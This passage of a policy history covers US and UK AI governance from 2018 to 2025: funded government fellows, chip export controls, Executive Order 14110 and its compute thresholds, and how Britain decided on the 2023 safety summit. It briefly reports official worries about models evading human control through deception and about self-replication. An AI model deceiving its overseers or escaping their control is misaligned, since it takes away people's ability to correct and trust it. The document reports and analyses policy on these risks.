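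In Washington, outside donors can pay for such staff. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profit organisations cover the salaries of fellows who work in the federal government. Remco Zwetsloot, formerly of CSET, set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy. It places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices and agencies. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service.

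GovAI's fellows spend three months in Oxford on a research project and then look for jobs. The fellowship took 12 people in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 36 in 2024, when 9,700 applied. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), some of the 2024 group went on to the British technology department, the EU's AI Office and the US Department of Commerce, and others to Google DeepMind.

Some senior people also moved into government. Matheny left CSET for the White House in 2021, where he advised on technology and national security, and in 2022 became head of RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Ben Buchanan, who had run CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, also joined the White House in 2021 and became its special adviser on AI. Within about five years, Jade Leung worked at GovAI in Oxford, which she helped to build up, at OpenAI, which GovAI's proposals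 would regulate, and at Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tested OpenAI's models. While at OpenAI, she was one of six lead authors of *Frontier AI Regulation*. She joined the institute soon after its launch, became its chief technology officer, and in 2025 was also made the prime minister's adviser on AI.

### The POLITICO investigations

In September and October 2023, the news organisation POLITICO published two investigations into these connections. Laurie Clarke wrote about London and the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's plans. One of Clarke's concerns was the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The center was a partner of the British government's new AI taskforce, which the investor Ian Hogarth chaired.

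Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, a taskforce member and the founder of the Alignment Research Center, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, Christiano was an OpenAI employee, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and a housemate of its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023, Karnofsky was advising Christiano's centre. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the living arrangement when it announced the grant, but a donor's disclosure in 2017 gave the British public little information about a government adviser in 2023. The technology department did not respond when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

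Brendan Bordelon's article on Washington concentrated on AI fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a Fortune newsletter, set out the main findings. Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was leading the chamber's work on AI with three other senators, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the departments of defence, state and homeland security and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules.

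Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, which monitors Congress, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy had ties to the industry through its grant to OpenAI and Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. Other critics feared that attention to long-term risks would divert Congress from passing rules on present harms that might restrict technology companies sooner.

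Open Philanthropy and its grantees have defended the work as public-interest advice on a subject that governments understand poorly. When David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, revived the accusations in November 2025, a foundation spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that technology had greatly improved human life and that AI had enormous potential. The spokesperson said the foundation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks, which also concerned leaders of both parties. GovAI likewise says it aims to help institutions that are short of expertise make better decisions. These replies address the charge of scaremongering better than the charge of conflicts of interest, because a donor can be sincere and still have a stake in the result.

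Lazzaro's word "covertly" was too strong, because Open Philanthropy publishes many of its grants and Horizon lists its fellows. Lazzaro also pointed out that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. A dozen fellows' salaries come to far less, though fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

There is strong evidence that these groups had access, but much less that any particular decision would have gone differently without it. A senator already interested in AI is more likely to take on an AI fellow, so it is unclear whether the interest or the fellow came first. Blumenthal had also heard about licensing from others, including Sam Altman, who recommended it at a hearing in May 2023. Schumer's forums that autumn also covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, with only one session on "doomsday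 scenarios", and Congress did not pass a licensing law. The Future of Humanity Institute had access to the Commons committee in 2016, but the MPs included none of its long-term concerns in their conclusions.

Matheny made the most direct claim of influence. At an internal meeting in October 2023, according to the Washington Examiner, he said RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that the White House was about to announce. He was in a position to know, but heads of research organisations have good reason to make such claims to their staff, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying a footnote to drafting a clause. The executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October contains a more specific trace. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned in July.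 Officials may have taken the figure from their paper or from them directly, or may have picked a round number above what the largest models of the day had used.

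## The United States: from competition with China to reporting rules for large models

By the time President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, Congress and the White House had treated AI as a national security matter for about five years. For most of that time, they worried chiefly that China would overtake the United States in AI and use its lead for military and political ends. They paid much less attention to whether American AI systems could themselves do great harm, by helping someone make a weapon or by escaping their developers' control. That concern entered presidential policy in 2023, alongside the one about China.

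### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018, in the annual law that authorises defence spending. The *Preface* to the commission's final report lists the subjects Congress wanted it to examine. Most concern keeping ahead of other countries, such as competitiveness, research funding and the supply of skilled workers, but the list also includes ethical concerns and the risks of military use.

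Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The other 13 members included Jason Matheny of CSET and, as Inside Defense reported, executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. All four companies sell computing services to the government, so they stood to gain from the spending the commission later recommended. The commissioners later called transparency one of their two guiding principles, but they met in private at first and opened their meetings only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, won a court ruling against them in 2020.

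The final report came out in March 2021. Schmidt and Work gave its main warning in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They considered China an equal in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and thought it might take the overall lead within a decade. They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI widely by 2025. They also worried that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. Inside Defense observed that the commission framed most of its findings in terms of competition with China.

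The commission mostly recommended spending and reorganisation. The executive summary of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* asked Congress to double non-military spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also called for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and to coordinate with allies on export controls for chipmaking equipment. Schmidt and Work thought it might take $35 billion to revive domestic chip manufacturing. In July 2022 Congress approved $39 billion in subsidies for this purpose.

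The commission dealt with safety mainly as something the government needed in order to use AI with confidence. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* says that AI systems are often brittle at the limits of their competence, and that those limits are hard to predict. It argues that the usual ways of testing military equipment cannot give enough assurance, so the government needs an entirely new kind of testing. The commission wanted the Pentagon to test its systems continuously, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to supply standards and metrics. It reasoned that if AI systems kept failing, officials would not adopt them and Congress would not fund them.

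These recommendations covered systems the government itself used, and would not have required a company to tell anyone about a powerful model it was developing for the public. Ritchie and colleagues describe the commission as cautious about regulation in general and more interested in making existing rules flexible. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on that principle in November 2024.

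Some of the people worried about AI itself had tried to widen the commission's view. In September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence sent it their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*. They accepted that the United States should try to keep its commercial and military edge, but argued that competition between great powers could not be the only concern. Covid-19, which had by then killed more than 200,000 Americans, supported their argument. They warned of arms races, of automated systems escalating a conflict without anyone intending it, and of failures in power grids or nuclear command systems. They listed "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals" as one possible cause of such failures, putting the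 old worry about carelessly specified goals in language a defence official could accept.

In its final report, the commission agreed that the pandemic called for a broader idea of national security and wanted biosecurity to become a top priority. It may have reached this view independently, since it had already published several papers on the pandemic. The report's executive summary does not discuss AI systems escaping human control.

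### The chip export controls

The Biden administration soon went further than the commission had asked. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, spoke at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he named computing, including chips and AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the next decade. Earlier policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead, but Sullivan said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*).

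Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rules that put this into practice. According to its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters needed a licence to sell China the most powerful computing chips, machines containing them, or anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer. To stop China from making its own, the bureau also restricted equipment and supplies for factories that could produce advanced chips. For logic chips, which carry out calculations, "advanced" meant made with processes of 16 or 14 nanometres or below. If the factory belonged to a Chinese company, officials would normally refuse the licence. American engineers also needed permission to help such a factory.

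The rules also covered many chips made outside the United States. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a note in a law journal, explains that every high-end chip in the world had some connection to American technology and that China had no substitutes of equal quality. Fortune (2022) quoted Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who considered the controls much tougher than anything President Trump had imposed on China.

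Commerce officials gave two main reasons. They said China used advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make its military decisions faster and more accurate. They also said it used the technology to watch its own citizens and abuse their rights. Both reasons concerned how a rival government would use working AI, and the officials did not mention accidents or loss of control. Companies in the United States could still buy as many of the same chips as they liked.

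China complained to the World Trade Organization that December. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, made slower versions, just outside the limits, for Chinese customers. The bureau tightened the limits a year later, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

The controls showed that a government could use computing power to influence AI development. Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this influence is unusually strong because many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three companies. By comparison, each kind of equipment under the main nuclear export regime has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield wants governments to use this influence for safety as well, by letting a developer accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it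 submits to oversight.

### Meetings and promises in 2023

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March, senior officials took more interest in what American companies were building. On 4 May 2023 Vice-President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. Two of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had been writing about the dangers of AI since before their companies had products. Biden joined briefly and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". Harris said afterwards that companies had an ethical, moral and legal responsibility to make their products safe. The meeting produced no obligations, but that day the administration announced $140 million for new AI research institutes and said that several developers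 would let hackers test their models in public at a convention in August.

Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing with a recording of an imitation of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He later read out Altman's 2015 statement about the threat from superhuman machine intelligence and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, and Altman answered the question about jobs. When the senators returned to his worst fears, he said that the industry might cause significant harm to the world and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

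Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, safety standards that included tests for whether a model could copy itself to other computers, and audits by outside experts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, also favoured an agency, with safety reviews before release like those for new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and wanted Congress to regulate risky uses rather than the technology itself. When asked which models should need a licence, Altman said a threshold based on the amount of computation would be easiest, but he would prefer one based on what a model could do. Congress did not create the agency he proposed.

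The White House turned to voluntary promises, as it did again with its accord of 2026. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments, and eight more companies joined in September. The most important for frontier AI were:

- to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release, including for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks and for the ability to self-replicate;
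- to share information about risks and attempts to evade safeguards with governments and one another;
- to protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- to publish reports on what new models could do, where they failed and what risks they posed.

The companies also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, reward outsiders who reported flaws, study effects such as bias and loss of privacy, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

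Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, so they required no changes to GPT-4 or its rivals. The text set no level of danger at which a company would have to withhold a model, and no official was responsible for checking compliance. Several of the companies were already doing much of what they promised. Still, the list of things to test for was new in American policy. The National Security Commission had worried about what rivals, terrorists and criminals would do with AI, while the White House asked American companies to look for dangers in their own products, including the risk that a model might spread by itself.

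### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register. The rules for developers of the largest models are in a short passage near the beginning, and most of the order covers other matters, such as discrimination, jobs, privacy and the government's own use of AI.

Congress had passed no law on such models, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law from the Korean War best known for letting presidents tell factories to put military orders first. The act also lets the government demand information from companies about their capacity to supply the national defence. Biden used this power to tell the commerce secretary to require reports within 90 days from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

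The order defines this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. For example, such a model might make it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit weaknesses in a wide range of computer systems, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The National Science and Technology Council had set such worries aside in 2016, seven years before the order made the possibility of a model deceiving the people in charge of it part of a legal definition.

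Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who possessed the model's weights, and how they protected both from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. NIST was to write guidance for these tests, and until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events, and self-replication. The order did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model, and this passage did not specify what they should do if the test results were bad.

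Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had fast connections, and could together in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 12 days, but real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity, so a month would be more realistic. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

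### The thresholds in practice

A company may not know whether a model meets the order's definition until it tests the model, so Biden also set provisional thresholds, which the commerce secretary could replace. Companies had to report a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order doesn't explain the difference, but such models are usually much smaller than chatbots, and a single general threshold would not have covered them.

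Anyone who knows the size of a language model and of its training data can estimate the computation with a simple formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error takes roughly four more, for a total of about six.

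Llama 3.1, a model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is a little over a third of the general threshold, so Meta would not have had to report it on that ground. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would be above it:

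6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

When Biden signed the order, probably no model exceeded the general threshold. Belfield puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold. The biological threshold was much closer to the amount of computation developers were already using. In June 2024, the American company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model that it said took about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

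### The dispute over compute thresholds

Critics usually object that such thresholds measure computation rather than danger, since a small model may be good at designing toxins and a large one may be harmless. Sara Hooker, who led a research group at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relation between computation and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support rules of this kind. Belfield agrees that regulating by capability would be more direct, but argues that by the time anyone discovers a dangerous capability, somebody may already have stolen the model. Officials can also check a developer's figure for computation against the size of its data centre. A crude threshold is also easier to defend if developers who cross it have to file a report than if they face a ban.

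Better training methods pose a harder problem, because they let developers get the same abilities from less computation. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which matched some leading American models on many tests. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about one-thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek trained the model with the slower chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market before the bureau tightened its limits.

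The order required the commerce secretary to update the thresholds regularly, but it is not obvious whether they should go up or down. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time, so that it continues to cover only the few largest models. But if models are coming to need less compute for the same abilities, a rising threshold could exclude models that would have worried officials a year earlier. Officials would need to test models below the threshold to find out, and the order did not require reports on most of those.

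A threshold for training also misses capabilities a model gains afterwards, through added tools or more computation on each question, as with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if methods improved greatly, or if developers could spread training over many distant data centres.

Smaller companies and open-source developers feared that reporting rules would favour large firms that could afford lawyers. This objection was weak against the 2023 threshold. Start-ups and universities without a very rich partner could not pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, and for any company that could, the paperwork would cost little by comparison. The objection would become stronger if cheaper chips let more companies reach a fixed threshold, or if officials lowered the threshold to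 keep up with better training methods.

Conservative critics also objected to the rules' legal basis. They argued that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to increase production in an emergency, and that nobody had declared an emergency in AI. The administration could reply that the Commerce Department routinely used the act to survey defence suppliers, but reports on a model's ability to design weapons differ considerably from a survey of factories. No court ruled on the question. Because the rules rested on an executive order, a new president could also cancel them without Congress.

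### Revocation and what survived it

In January 2024 the White House said that the Commerce Department had begun to require the reports. The government did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how much officials learned. In September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it.

Competition with China remained as important as before. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that this was the commission's top recommendation.

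The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed a replacement that made "global AI dominance" the aim of policy, and Vice-President Vance took a similar message to the Paris summit in February. The new order (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one and to write an action plan.

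The compulsory reports lost their legal basis the month before the first models that outside researchers estimate took more than 10^26 operations to train, such as xAI's Grok 3, began to appear. If their developers sent the government any information about them during 2024, it has not been made public.

Other measures lasted longer. The export controls were based on a 2018 law rather than Biden's order. Trump kept most of them, although in December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed. NIST's guidance on generative AI remained available, and the government's AI safety institute continued under a new name. In September 2025 California passed an act that uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier models. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

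The action plan, *Winning the Race*, appeared in July 2025. Most of it is about building data centres, removing regulations and beating China. But the administration also wanted federal experts to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, including the risk that models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

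## The United Kingdom, March to June 2023: how the summit was decided

On 29 March 2023 the British government said it would be premature to regulate the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Ten weeks later, on 7 June, it announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. Official documents from the time record most of the steps in between. The main gap is Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's meeting on 24 May with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The government published a short statement that day, but the more revealing accounts of the conversation are in articles journalists published more than 18 months later.

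### Policy up to March 2023

The UK government had already taken a position on long-term AI risk in its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021 under Boris Johnson. In a passage headed "The longer term", ministers admitted that artificial general intelligence might sound like science fiction, but pointed out that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". They took "the firm stance" that the government should watch the technology, take the possibility of general AI seriously and steer its development in a "human-aligned direction". This was a change from the White House's advice in 2016 that such concerns should have little effect on policy. Ministers also thought that AI could transform the world long before any system "wakes up", and that the government should consider threats from existing technology alongside the extreme risks.

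The practical commitments were modest. A small team called the Office for AI was to coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, and the government's "first focus" remained the economic and social effects of systems already in use.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, five weeks after Sunak became prime minister, and had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. It did not fit British policy well. The government wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors, so the medicines regulator would handle a diagnostic tool and the financial regulator a lending tool. A chatbot that could offer medical advice, draft a contract and write computer code did not clearly belong to any of them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, did all three better.

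The government published its white paper on AI regulation two weeks later. It conceded that researchers did not agree on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do, but thought that regulating them specifically would be "premature" and could stifle innovation. It also declined to make developers more liable, arguing that too much responsibility for what other people did with a model would hamper innovation. The law firm Walker Morris (2023) told its clients that large language models would still be a core focus of the government's monitoring.

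The white paper mentions extreme risks in a box about a proposed central team, which would look out for dangers that no single regulator covered. Its examples of "high impact but low probability" risks are existential risks from artificial general intelligence and biosecurity risks from AI. Officials therefore knew about the worry but treated it only as something to monitor. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote that Britain had an opportunity to "lead the global conversation" on regulating foundation models. This ambition predates the Downing Street meeting by two months, which is relevant to who thought of a summit.

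A week before the white paper, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The signatories also wanted new regulators dedicated to AI, strict certification and rules on liability for harm. They included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, the London technology investor Ian Hogarth and the director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The signatories and British ministers largely agreed that nobody understood these models well. For that reason, the signatories wanted laboratories to stop building larger ones, while ministers preferred to wait before making rules.

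The leading laboratories did not pause, but the letter had some effect in Parliament. On 17 April the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited it in a debate on data protection. Ritchie and colleagues report that he argued companies should have to show their systems were safe, rather than users having to prove that a system's design had harmed them. In July Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI in 2018, complained that the white paper would amount to "toothless exhortation".

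### Hogarth's essay and the taskforce, April 2023

On 13 April the *Financial Times* published an essay by Hogarth titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Hogarth had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018, and he held shares in AI companies, so he stood to profit from the industry he was criticising. He warned against a reckless pursuit of general AI, thought that governments might have to regulate it, and wrote that the race could be slowed.

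Eleven days later the government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. This probably had nothing to do with the essay, because the taskforce was originally meant more to join the race than to slow it. Ministers wanted Britain to have "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models, so that it would not depend entirely on foreign companies, and they wanted public services and businesses to adopt the technology. The economy was growing slowly, with weak productivity and stagnant business investment, and Sunak hoped that technology would help. Ministers also hoped that Britain would become "a global standard bearer" for safety, but they planned to spend the money on public procurement and infrastructure.

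The government modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, which had been unusually free to make decisions quickly. This freedom proved important because it meant the new taskforce could also change its purpose quickly.

In early May Geoffrey Hinton said he had left Google so he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that he partly regretted his life's work. Later that month the leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in Hiroshima and agreed in general terms to take a shared approach to AI.

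### The Downing Street meeting, 24 May

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had been at the White House on 4 May. On 24 May they and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind met Sunak and his technology secretary, Chloe Smith, in Downing Street.

The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) is a joint statement that the two sides issued the same day. According to the statement, they discussed safety measures the companies were considering, ways for countries to collaborate, and risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak said Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion on guardrails. The company heads agreed to work closely with the taskforce. The statement mentions neither a summit nor access to unreleased models.

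TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that after some polite conversation about what AI could do for the British economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. TIME also reports that he then invited them to a summit Britain was planning for November, and got each of them to agree to let the government test new models before release.

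The only declaration that fits this description is the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety did not publish until 30 May, six days after the meeting. The pause letter was already public, but none of the three had signed it. The sources may still be right. All three men's names were on the extinction statement when it came out, so they must have signed it earlier, and somebody could have told Downing Street. Alternatively, the sources, looking back much later, may have confused this meeting with a conversation after 30 May.

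TIME's mention of November is also doubtful. When Sunak announced the summit in June, he said only that it would take place in the autumn. The government named the month on 24 August, in a press release (Bletchley Park, 2023). The journalist therefore probably added "November" in hindsight, and it is unclear whether Sunak invited his guests to a planned event or told them about an idea he had in mind.

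The accounts of the testing agreement are easier to reconcile. Sunak announced on 12 June that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, and TIME's profile of Matt Clifford, who later led the summit negotiations, dates the deals to June. The company heads may well have agreed in principle on 24 May and left the wording to their staff. That would also explain why the joint statement mentions only working closely with the taskforce.

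### The extinction statement and the announcement, 30 May to 12 June

The Center for AI Safety is a small American non-profit. Its one-sentence statement is that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it.

The sentence does not propose any policy. The pause letter had called on companies to stop training larger models for six months, which would have been a major sacrifice, while the new statement asked nothing specific of them. This made it easier to sign but less informative about what the signatories wanted governments to do. Still, the people building the most capable models had signed it, so a prime minister could no longer easily dismiss the worry as the opinion of outsiders.

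The UK government's press release of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions near the top that dozens of leading experts had warned the previous week that AI could endanger humanity. The summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", and how countries could reduce them together. The release includes supportive quotations from Hassabis, Amodei, and executives at Microsoft, the American software company Palantir and the British AI firm Faculty. It doesn't quote any critic of these companies or anyone from a campaign group.

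Sunak announced the summit in Washington the day before he met President Biden. According to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), he wanted to persuade Biden that Britain should take a leading role, and hoped for a global AI regulator based in Britain and an international research centre like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The press release mentions neither, and neither was created. The summit was a smaller request because it needed no treaty or permanent budget, and Biden could support it without giving up any control over American companies.

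On 12 June Sunak opened London Tech Week, an industry conference. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) reported beforehand that he would present Britain as a possible home for the global regulator. In the speech he said that AI's pioneers were themselves warning about "the most extreme risks of all", and that leading on AI therefore also meant leading on AI safety.

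### Who proposed the summit

The published evidence does not establish who first suggested the summit. According to TIME, the invitation came from Sunak. *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?* (O'Malley, 2023) calls the summit the prime minister's "brainchild". But Ritchie and colleagues, citing a December 2024 POLITICO article, write that the three company heads argued at their meeting with Sunak that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI.

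These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Downing Street already had a plan on 24 May, the company heads were encouraging it; if not, they may have given Sunak the idea, or made him more confident in one he already had. The two sides also have reasons to remember the meeting differently. Former officials would like the summit to have been a British initiative. It is a little awkward for the companies to have suggested an event where governments would discuss how to control them, though it might also make them look responsible.

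The idea of a summit was not new. The House of Lords committee had recommended a global summit in 2018, and Johnson had invited the UN General Assembly to one in 2019. Since March 2023 the government had been saying that it wanted to lead the international conversation on foundation models, so it would not have needed the head of an American company to suggest a summit. Most likely, the company heads supported an idea that already suited the government, and their promise to take part made it practical. A summit on frontier AI would have been hard to organise and not very useful without the companies that built the technology.

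It is much clearer that Sunak made the decision. He announced the summit himself two weeks after the meeting, and there is no sign that Parliament or another government had asked for it. He decided so quickly that the announcement gave no date or venue.

### How the taskforce turned to safety

The taskforce's change of purpose is easier to follow because the government described its work publicly several times within two months. In April, ministers emphasised sovereign capabilities and adoption. According to the joint statement of 24 May, the taskforce would "advance approaches to AI safety" and inform international approaches, so the new emphasis dates from the meeting with the company heads at the latest. But in the press release of 7 June, the government again described the taskforce as helping to "build and adopt" safe AI.

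On 18 June the government appointed Hogarth chairman of the taskforce. He had signed the pause letter less than three months earlier, at about the time the government was calling regulation premature. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and a "key focus" in the coming months would be safety research to prepare for the summit. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Smith, the technology secretary, still said that the taskforce would help build British capabilities and deliver growth.

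The change also had a practical reason. In TIME's profile *Ian Hogarth*, Hogarth explained that some companies were spending $100 million on a single training run, so Britain could not compete with them in building frontier models. The taskforce's whole budget would have paid for about one such run. Safety research was "much less capital-intensive", he said, and few outside the companies were funding it. The original plan for sovereign capabilities was therefore probably unaffordable from the start, at least at the frontier, but the same money could make Britain one of the world's largest public funders of safety research.

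Testing models also required access to them, and officials soon found they had secured little. TIME reports that when Sunak announced the deal on 12 June, his staff were still working out what "early or priority access" meant. They first asked for the models' weights, which would have let the government run and inspect the models on its own secure computers and test them on secret material such as nuclear designs. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and if one government got them, others would ask too, including undemocratic ones. Copies on government computers would also have given thieves another target.

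Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, and privately admitted that it had been a mistake to ask. They still worried that a company might watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests or require testers to identify themselves. The testers would not type classified information into the models, and would ask about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones.

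The government negotiated from a weak position because it had no legal power to demand anything. Officials concluded that good relations with the companies mattered more than winning any one argument. The government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and it became the AI Safety Institute in November.

### Sunak's motives

Journalists and researchers have attributed several compatible motives to Sunak, with better evidence for some than for others.

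The main evidence that he was sincerely worried is TIME's account of 24 May, in which he raised the risks himself in a private meeting that could easily have stayed on investment. He would have had less reason to do this if he had wanted only good publicity. However, the sources are anonymous, and their story has the problem with dates described above. Some public evidence also supports the view that he was worried. He made the taskforce's chairman report directly to him, gave the job to a man who had just called for a pause in AI development, and let officials ask for the companies' most valuable property. But he did not propose a law, although a worried prime minister with a parliamentary majority might have been expected to.

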